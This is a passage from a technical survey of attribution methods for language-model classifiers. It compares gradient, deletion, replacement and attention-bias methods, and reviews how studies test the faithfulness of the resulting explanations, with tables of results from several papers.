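"Columbia" is the plausible answer, but that doesn't prove it is the faithful one. Still, the pattern on nearly empty inputs is hard to explain as evidence about politics. Bau Lab describes a variant that follows a curved route closer to the embeddings of real words, and reports better results on sentiment and question answering. This variant only reduces the problem, because the points between two words still don't correspond to any text.

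### Why this word and not that one

A gradient of one label's score mixes several kinds of evidence. In Yin and Neubig's example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient scores usually highlight the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". Asking why the model chose "barking" over "crying" highlights "dog", and asking why it chose "barking" over "walking" highlights "stop".

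The calculation takes the gradient of the difference between the two scores:

g* = gradient of [score of the target − score of the foil]

The contrastive version of gradient times input is then g* · e. Because the dot product distributes over subtraction, this equals the target's ordinary score minus the foil's. The contrastive gradient norm is the length of g*, which generally differs from the target's gradient norm minus the foil's. For removal, Yin and Neubig use the same subtraction as the contrastive gain, but zero the word's embedding instead of deleting the word.

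They tested all three versions on pairs of sentences in which one word decides whether the grammar is right. A rule picked out the word that should matter, such as "teenagers" for choosing "themselves" over "herself". Each ranking score below is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first such word, so a perfect score is 1. In a separate study, ten graduate students tried to predict which of two words GPT-2 would choose.

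| Explanation | Ranking, GPT-2 | Ranking, GPT-Neo | Correct predictions by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random scores for the ranking) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 61.4% |
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.59 | – |
| Contrastive gradient norm | 0.60 | 0.61 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.57 | 64.0% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 0.64 | 0.59 | 65.6% |
| Removal | 0.61 | 0.64 | 63.1% |
| Contrastive removal | 0.65 | 0.71 | 64.6% |

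Contrast improved every method, and without it the gradients ranked words no better than chance. But the gains in users' accuracy were small. Out of 800 answers per condition, contrast added 13 correct answers for gradients and 12 for removal, differences that Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. The benefit was clearer in how often users found removal helpful, which rose from 47% of the time to 65% with contrast.

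The rankings also measure agreement with grammar rules, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Contrastive explanations had no clear advantage when the model chose the wrong word, which makes sense because a model that gets the grammar wrong may not have used the word the rule picks out.

Contrastive explanations add little when there are only two labels. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared the words that contrastive and ordinary explanations selected for positive and negative reviews, using a method that passes a label's score back through the network layer by layer. The agreement was 0.99, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that an explanation of "positive" already covers the contrast with "negative", the only alternative.

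With five medical occupations as labels, people marked an average of four words to explain why someone was, say, a surgeon and not a physician, and eight to explain why she was a surgeon. The models' contrastive and non-contrastive explanations still matched people's choices about equally well. A developer with a two-label spam filter can therefore skip the contrast, but one who sorts messages into "refund", "complaint" and "question" should probably compute it for the second most likely label.

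### Gradients of the whole prediction

Jacobian Scopes extend the gradient norm to other features of a model's output. Just before it predicts a token, a language model produces a list of numbers, y, from which it calculates all the probabilities. The Jacobian Jₜ is the table of how fast each number in y changes with each number in token t's embedding. The influence of the token is

influence of token t = length of vᵀJₜ

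where v selects the feature to explain. One backward pass gives the influence of every token. Liu and colleagues propose three choices of v:

- Semantic Scope follows the score of one chosen token, such as a label, and is the ordinary gradient norm.
- Fisher Scope follows the direction in which a small change in y would most alter the probabilities as a whole.
- Temperature Scope follows the length of y, which controls how concentrated the probabilities are.

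To compare the methods, they zeroed the embeddings of the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how much the correct word's log-probability fell. These are the summary scores on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a test in which the last word is predictable only from the whole passage. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
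|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.26 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.35 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 0.42 | 0.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.29 | 1.43 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |

All the gradient methods beat random choice, and most of the differences among those that need little compute are small. Integrated gradients need much more compute but never came first here, and for the smallest Gemma model they were not far above random choice. On German-to-English translation, they tied for first place for one model, the larger Gemma.

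Fisher and Temperature Scope did well without using the correct word. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that shape the whole set of probabilities also drive any particular prediction. That may hold for predicting the next word, but it is less useful for explaining a label, because an unsigned score that ignores the label can't show whether a phrase made "fraud" more or less likely. The experiment also compares gradient methods only with one another and with chance, so it doesn't show whether any of them finds the important words better than removing words one at a time.

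### Optimising the model's attention

Gradients should save the most computation on long texts, but they do badly there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long irrelevant passage and asked the model for the password. Only the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question should matter. The table shows the share of the total score that those parts received for Mistral 7B.

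| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

Attention Bias Optimization is Zhang and colleagues' own method. It adds an adjustable number αᵢ, the bias, to the score that determines how much attention each token i gets in every layer, then uses gradients to search for the biases that minimise

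−log p(y | x, α) + λ × Σ σ(αᵢ)

The first term rewards biases that make the label y more probable. The second penalises large biases. In it, σ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A token's score is its final bias. The search takes 50 to 200 steps, each with a run and a backward pass, so it is slower than deletion for 40 phrases but far faster than deleting 10,000 tokens one by one.

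Even this method placed about 85% of its score on irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens, but only about 72 of the tokens were relevant. A relevant token received on average about 25 times the score of an irrelevant one, compared with 1.6 times for the gradient norm. The 85% is large because small errors on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. A heat map that coloured only the highest scores might hide most of these errors.

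A second experiment supports this more favourable reading, even for simple gradients. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3 14B questions about them. Gradient times input worked well for discarding half of the tokens, with accuracy of 79.3%, against 81.7% for the new method and 45.5% for random removal. It was much worse at picking out the few sentences that mattered. With 95% of the tokens removed, its accuracy was 9.8%, against 51.2% for the new method.

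The new method also has problems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs. Lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the attention weights, so the search has no natural stopping point and the scores depend partly on when it ends. A high bias shows that extra attention to a token would support the label, but it doesn't show that the label depended on that token in the original run.

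### Combining the approaches

Bau Lab's notes recommend gradients for quick exploration and call removal the ground truth for checking them. That is sensible for a developer with open weights, who can use one backward pass to choose a few dozen candidate phrases from a long document and then delete each in turn. But when evidence is redundant, as in the toy function, the gradient and the removal score can both be zero, so their agreement doesn't show that a phrase is unimportant.

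| Approach | Access needed | Model runs for 40 phrases | Question it answers | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Label probabilities | 41 | What happens to the label without this phrase? | Redundant evidence scores near zero |
| Replacement | Label probabilities and a second language model | About 4,000 with 100 substitutes each | How does this phrase compare with likely alternatives? | The second model puts the phrase back |
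| Combinations | Label probabilities | Hundreds to thousands | How do the phrases share or combine their effects? | Scores depend on fragments nobody would write |
| Gradient times input | Weights | One run and one backward pass | Roughly what would zeroing this embedding do? | Noise and saturation |
| Integrated gradients | Weights and a baseline | Usually 20 to 300, each with a backward pass | How does the change from the baseline divide among the tokens? | Artificial inputs along the route distort the scores |

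## How faithfulness is tested, and where the tests disagree

All four approaches can be applied correctly to the same message and give four different answers, because each defines "without this phrase" differently. Deletion removes the phrase and joins the text on either side, while replacement puts other text in its place. Methods that score combinations also remove other phrases, and gradient methods don't remove any text.

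A developer can compare a classifier's labels with labels that people chose, but nobody has a list of the words each label really depended on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness relative to one kind of intervention, such as masking words. Scores are faithful if they predict the effects of that intervention to within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training included texts altered in the same way. By this standard, gradients predict badly, because the effect of a tiny change is a poor guide to the effect of removing a word. Removal methods fail because most models weren't trained on texts with such gaps.

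On this definition, a heat map's faithfulness depends on how the text is changed, so the same map can predict the effects of masking well but the effects of deletion badly.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

Most tests use two measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. If an explanation selects a set of words r from the text x, then for the label y

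comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x∖r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected words makes the label less probable. It has low sufficiency, because the selected words alone keep the label about as probable as before. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low value means the words are sufficient.

For the restaurant review, suppose that "the waiter was rude" on its own gives "negative" a probability of 0.93:

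| Selected clauses | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the waiter was rude | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| both complaints | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| but the view was lovely | 0.97 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.70 |

The complaint about the waiter is enough for the label, but its low comprehensiveness shows that the selection leaves out other evidence.

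A heat map contains scores, not a selection, so the tester has to decide how many words to take. DeYoung and colleagues take as many as people marked on average, or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. A deletion curve avoids the choice by removing everything, one piece at a time, in order of importance. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 for an empty text:

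| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three | Average probability | Average fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiter, food, view | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| view, food, waiter | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The average probability is the area under the deletion curve, and lower is better. The average fall in probability is the area over the curve, which many papers abbreviate as AOPC, and higher is better. For a given text, the two measures always rank explanations the same way.

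Single removal produces the order in the first row, which is the best of the six possible orders. But its scores for the two complaints, 0.10 and 0.06, add up to only 0.16, far less than the fall of 0.70 when both are removed. The deletion curve doesn't reflect this gap because it uses only the ranking. Infidelity, one of the tests in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, also uses the sizes of the scores. It is the average squared difference between the actual change in output and the change the scores predict, taken over many alterations of the text. In the review, the difference for removing both complaints is 0.54 before squaring.

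Sufficiency and comprehensiveness figures from different papers may not be comparable because the formulas differ. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses both terms for how often the label changes, not how far its probability falls. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures how much of the original output remains, so a good explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness.

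DeYoung and colleagues say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question. Their results for film reviews show why agreement with people can't be the measure. A model's attention weights matched the words people had marked better than LIME's scores did (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME's scores had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

### Tests that favour their own kind

Suppose an auditor ranks words by how far the label's probability falls when she deletes each one, then tests the ranking by deleting the top word. No other method can beat hers at this step, because she chose the word by the same measurement. Her advantage shrinks but doesn't vanish as she deletes more words, since the effects of words depend on one another. LIME and Shapley values share some of this advantage because they are also computed from texts with missing words, while gradient methods estimate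 the effect of a removal without carrying it out.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) includes a method that searches for the masking order with the best score on the faithfulness test itself. On film reviews, the method came first, with 56.4 against 51.6 for single removal. This shows that the search worked, but not that the test measures the right thing.

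Another test checks completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the total change from the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods with this property pass trivially, so integrated gradients would pass even if every word it highlighted looked absurd.

Winning many tests of the same kind adds little evidence that a method is faithful. The method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) improved on its starting point in all 40 comparisons on two datasets. But every comparison involved replacing sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, so if the model reacts oddly to those tokens, all 40 results could be affected.

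This circularity is harmless if the reader wants to know what deleting a phrase would do, as a customer whose message was blocked might. It is a problem when someone reports the method that scores best on a deletion test as the most faithful method in general.

### When the replacement changes the ranking

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, examined whether the result of a faithfulness test depends on what replaces the removed text. They explained the labels given by two versions of Gemma 2B, a small language model. They fine-tuned one version on each classification task and used the other, which follows general instructions, without further training.

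Their own test uses a second language model as an editor:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest.
2. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the runner-up label.
3. If the classifier's label doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.
4. Record the percentage masked. A lower figure counts as more faithful.

They compared three such editors with deletion, two kinds of placeholder token and blocked attention. To see how unnatural the results were, they counted a text as out-of-distribution if the classifier found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges in this table cover three attribution methods, on film reviews:

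| What happened to the important words | Out-of-distribution, fine-tuned model | Out-of-distribution, off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|
| An editor rewrote them | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Attention blocked | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

For the fine-tuned model, all seven ways of altering the text ranked the attribution methods similarly. For the off-the-shelf model, only the three editors produced similar rankings, so the ranking depended on the choice of replacement. This matters because many developers now use language models as classifiers without task-specific training.

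For the fine-tuned model, the similar rankings are better evidence than the near-zero figures that the replacement made little difference. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens a model's general knowledge of language, which it needs to recognise odd text. A fine-tuned model may therefore no longer assign a low probability to a broken sentence, yet still label it oddly.

Here are the average percentages masked on film reviews, with one of the editors:

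| Attribution method | Fine-tuned model | Off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Single removal | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 44.8 |

On news articles, no method consistently beat random order for the off-the-shelf model. Integrated gradients may have done badly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed at least 20.

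The editor test is also biased toward methods that find places where a small rewrite would change the meaning, even if the label didn't depend on the words there. For example, if "was" is masked in "the waiter was rude", the editor can write "wasn't" and reverse the label, although "was" is not evidence for any label. Agreement among the three editors doesn't rule out this bias, because they all learned the same task in the same way.

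### Scores that don't compare across models

Some researchers use these tests to decide which of two models is easier to explain. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show how this goes wrong. They ranked words with integrated gradients, masked them from the top down until the label changed, and gave a higher score when fewer words were enough. These are their results for two classifiers of toxic comments:

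| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Masking score | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Texts whose label never changed | 9% | 86% |

The classifiers are equally good, and nothing suggests that RoBERTa's explanations are worse, despite its low score. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. The low score may even be an advantage, because an attacker can't change RoBERTa's label by removing a few words.

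A classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words", from a film review, a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 71.7%, but masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%, because the model defaulted to "positive" with so little text left. The explanation included sensible words, but a test that masks words until the label changes would give it the lowest possible score.

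The problem doesn't depend on strange reactions to masks. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate it with two formulas that add up four inputs, each equal to 1:

| | Weights of the four inputs | Average fall with a perfect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First formula | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Second formula | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are exactly right, but the second formula gets a better score because it relies mostly on one input. Interactions between inputs also affect the best possible score, which was 0.925 for formulas that needed both inputs of a pair and 0.6 for formulas that needed only one of the two.

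In real classifiers on the same dataset, the best achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be excellent for one and poor for the other. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each result:

normalised score = (average fall − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

For the restaurant review, the possible range is 0.10 to 0.40, and single removal gets a perfect 1 after rescaling. Finding the limits of the range requires searching through orders of removal, which is slow for long texts, so Edin and colleagues also offer an approximation. In their experiments, rescaling sometimes changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models without rescaling.

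*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects its explanations. Removing layers could also change how the model reacts to missing words, so a change in the score could come from a change in the explanations or in that reaction. Rescaling corrects for the range of possible scores, but not for the second cause.

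### Models trained to accept masks

Like Hase and colleagues, Madsen and colleagues trained a model to handle gaps. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches that were half intact and half masked at a random rate between 0% and 100%. This did not reduce average accuracy on unmasked texts across 16 datasets. When they masked everything, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common label, which is the best one can expect with no text to read. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

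A statistical check of the models' internal values showed that, with the new training, masked texts consistently resembled the model's training texts, except on a few datasets when every word was masked.

They then masked the most important words in steps, recalculating the scores after each step to reveal redundant evidence. The results below measure how much faster accuracy fell than with random masking, so higher is better. SST-2 contains short film reviews, and bAbI-2 contains artificial stories with questions. "Unsigned" means evidence against the label counts the same as evidence for it.

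| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (unsigned) | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Single removal, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Single removal | 51.6 | 40.2 |

Single removal did much better than integrated gradients on the reviews and about as well on the stories. Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful, but the results on the stories don't support this. Whether a method kept the sign mattered at least as much as whether it used gradients. Among the unsigned methods, the gap between gradients and removal is small, so a study that compares an unsigned gradient with a signed removal score can't separate the effect of the sign from the effect of using gradients.

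This training makes the test valid, because the model now treats a mask as missing information. But the test still removes words by masking, so it still favors methods that do the same, and its results apply only to the retrained model. Madsen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a language model that follows instructions might need no retraining if the prompt explained that parts of the text had been redacted.

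### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also create the missing answer key. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented tokens to real datasets and let those tokens determine the label of the altered texts. There were three kinds of rule:

- One token decides the label.
- A token decides the label only if a second special token is also present.
- Two tokens decide the label by the order in which they appear.

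In one test, BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network, were trained on the original data plus 20% altered texts containing planted tokens. They labeled at least 99.7% of new altered texts correctly. Models trained only on the original data got 50% right, the same as guessing, so the planted tokens must have been responsible for the higher accuracy. A good explanation of the trained models' labels should therefore rank those tokens at the top.

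The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, averaged over the three datasets. For methods with several settings, it shows the result from one of the better ones.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
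| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The gradient norm, which many researchers had dismissed because it has no sign, was almost perfect for BERT but the worst method for the LSTM. A score near 0.5 on a two-token rule typically means that a method found only one of the tokens. LIME found single tokens reliably but was weaker on pairs. With BERT on short film reviews, integrated gradients found 71% of the ordered pairs when the baseline was mask tokens, but only 14% when it was padding.

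Planted rules give better evidence than any deletion curve, because the correct answer doesn't come from removing words. But they cover only what somebody thought to plant, and real evidence is often vaguer, such as a sarcastic tone spread over a paragraph. A planted token also decides the label alone or with one partner, so a method gains little on the test by separating strong evidence from weak, or evidence for a label from evidence against it. Bastings and colleagues trained only one copy of each model. They also left out single removal, the simplest method in this dispute, so their results don't test it directly. Brom and Weigang's test with invented words covered removal methods, but only for Laya.

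*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) trains models on data in which no word or position carries any information about the label. If an attribution method still tends to score particular words or positions higher, that bias probably doesn't come from anything the model learned about the label. The test works well as a control, but a method that passes it may still miss real evidence.

### Two recent comparisons

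Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, explained a classifier that predicts whether a medical study used rigorous methods. They chose 200 studies spread evenly over the range of the classifier's probabilities, to include many uncertain cases. They separately removed tokens that counted for "rigorous" and tokens that counted against it, and averaged the changes in the expected direction.

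| Method | All tokens (95% interval) | Tokens for "rigorous" | Tokens against |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 (0.200–0.244) | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 (0.202–0.247) | 0.326 | 0.026 |

The two methods tie on the test, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.367, and their ranks 0.275. They may agree more on the words a reader would notice, since most of the 80,901 tokens hardly matter and both methods picked out words such as "blind" and "randomly". Even so, the test can't show which heat map to believe where the two differ.

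One reason is that it averages over many steps, since the texts have about 400 tokens each. If one method removes a decisive word first, another removes it tenth, and removing it lowers the probability by 0.3, the average differs by only about 0.007. This is a third of the margin of error, although a reader looking at the five darkest words would see an important difference.

Zhou and colleagues note that nobody has a ground truth for such a classifier, and they use the measure to compare methods on one model. They also report that the all-padding baseline for integrated gradients had a probability of 11.7%, so it wasn't neutral and may have inflated the scores of words that favour "rigorous".

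In the other comparison, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FITCF*, needed important words to help a language model rewrite texts so that their labels would change. They took the words from explanations of a BERT classifier and checked the explanations with three measures. The last column is the rank correlation with single-removal scores. These are the results from the runs with their largest language model:

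| Dataset and method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with single removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: gradient | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| News: integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| News: LIME | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| News: SHAP | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Film reviews: gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Film reviews: integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Film reviews: LIME | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
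| Film reviews: SHAP | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

In the figures, LIME and SHAP beat both gradient methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the abstract and conclusion name LIME and integrated gradients as the best pair.

All three measures remove words, and the third measures how well a method agrees with deletion. LIME and SHAP learn their scores from texts with missing words, so they had an advantage on all three. Agreement with deletion was low for every method, so even methods based on removal can rank words very differently.

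Similar tests in other studies gave different results. Chen and colleagues had found that LIME did far worse than single removal for BERT. Integrated gradients tied with SHAP on medical studies, lost to it here, and did no better than chance in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test. The models, settings and removal operators varied, so these results don't support a single ranking of the methods. Nearly all the models were also far smaller than those companies now use to label texts.

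### When the model may not need the text

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing words is an unsuitable test of an explanation if the model ignores the text it has to label and answers from what it learned in training. A large language model may do this. For example, it may keep predicting a sentiment after someone has removed every word that expresses one.

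Much of the evidence comes from Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They masked the words that various explanations had selected and counted how often the label changed. One task was e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B before and after they fine-tuned it on the task:

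| Words masked | Labels changed, before | Labels changed, after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 68.7% |
| Those with the largest gradients | 0% | 50.0% |
| Those that people had marked | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| Random words | 0.3% | 27.0% |
| Those the model named when asked | 1.0% | 16.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the test couldn't distinguish a good explanation from random words because the models gave even an empty text the same label, which Fayyaz and colleagues call a collapsing prediction. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs. After fine-tuning, the same test ranked the explanations clearly, and the words Mistral itself named scored worse than random ones.

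These classifiers were close to guessing on this task, and current models are much better at it, so the collapse is probably rarer now. Models haven't become less likely to answer from memory, since newer ones know more. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* reports that when models write biographies from supplied sentences, removing the important sentences has a limited effect because the model can produce plausible text from memory.

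Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves give the obvious reply that if an explanation attributes a label to certain words, and the label stays the same without them, we have learned something about the explanation. For Mistral before fine-tuning, a blank heat map would have been correct. The comparison between methods failed because the text contained nothing for any of them to find.

The reply is right about collapsed predictions, where Brom and Weigang's empty-text run reveals the problem. It is less convincing when the model uses the text but could also answer from memory. One of Fayyaz and colleagues' examples pairs the claim that the Lincoln–Douglas debates took place in Alton, Illinois, with a passage that lists the towns. A model might use the passage when it is there and its memory when it isn't. Memory then acts like a second complaint in the restaurant review, except that no one can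 delete it. If the label stays the same after the passage is removed, the passage wasn't necessary, but the model may still have used it.

### Evidence that would settle each dispute

The best evidence for comparing deletion with replacement would be pairs of texts that people wrote themselves. For example, a company with a fraud filter has messages that customers sent, saw blocked, and sent again with one phrase missing or reworded. The filter's probabilities for the second versions would provide a standard independent of both methods. Deletion scores should predict the effect of leaving a phrase out, and replacement scores should predict the effect of rewording it. If deletion scores failed even on the messages with a phrase missing, the objection that deletion damages the text would be serious for that filter.

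A tester could decide whether single removal is good enough by checking which scores best predict the label's log-odds for combinations of phrases that no method had used. This would require long documents, because Brom and Weigang's requests were short enough to run every combination.

Researchers should repeat the planted-shortcut experiment to test gradients on current open-weight models, adding single removal and training several copies of each model. The planted rules should include redundant tokens and tokens that count against a label, because the unsigned gradient norm did so well on rules that had neither. If gradients still found the planted tokens as reliably as removal did, they would be the better choice for long texts because they are faster.

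A tester could address the dispute about memory by changing the passage to contradict the claim, instead of removing text. For example, the passage about the debates could list other towns and leave out Alton. If the model then rejects the claim, it used the passage, regardless of how it labeled the claim when the passage was missing. If it still accepts the claim, its memory outweighed the text, and highlighting any of the passage's words would be misleading.
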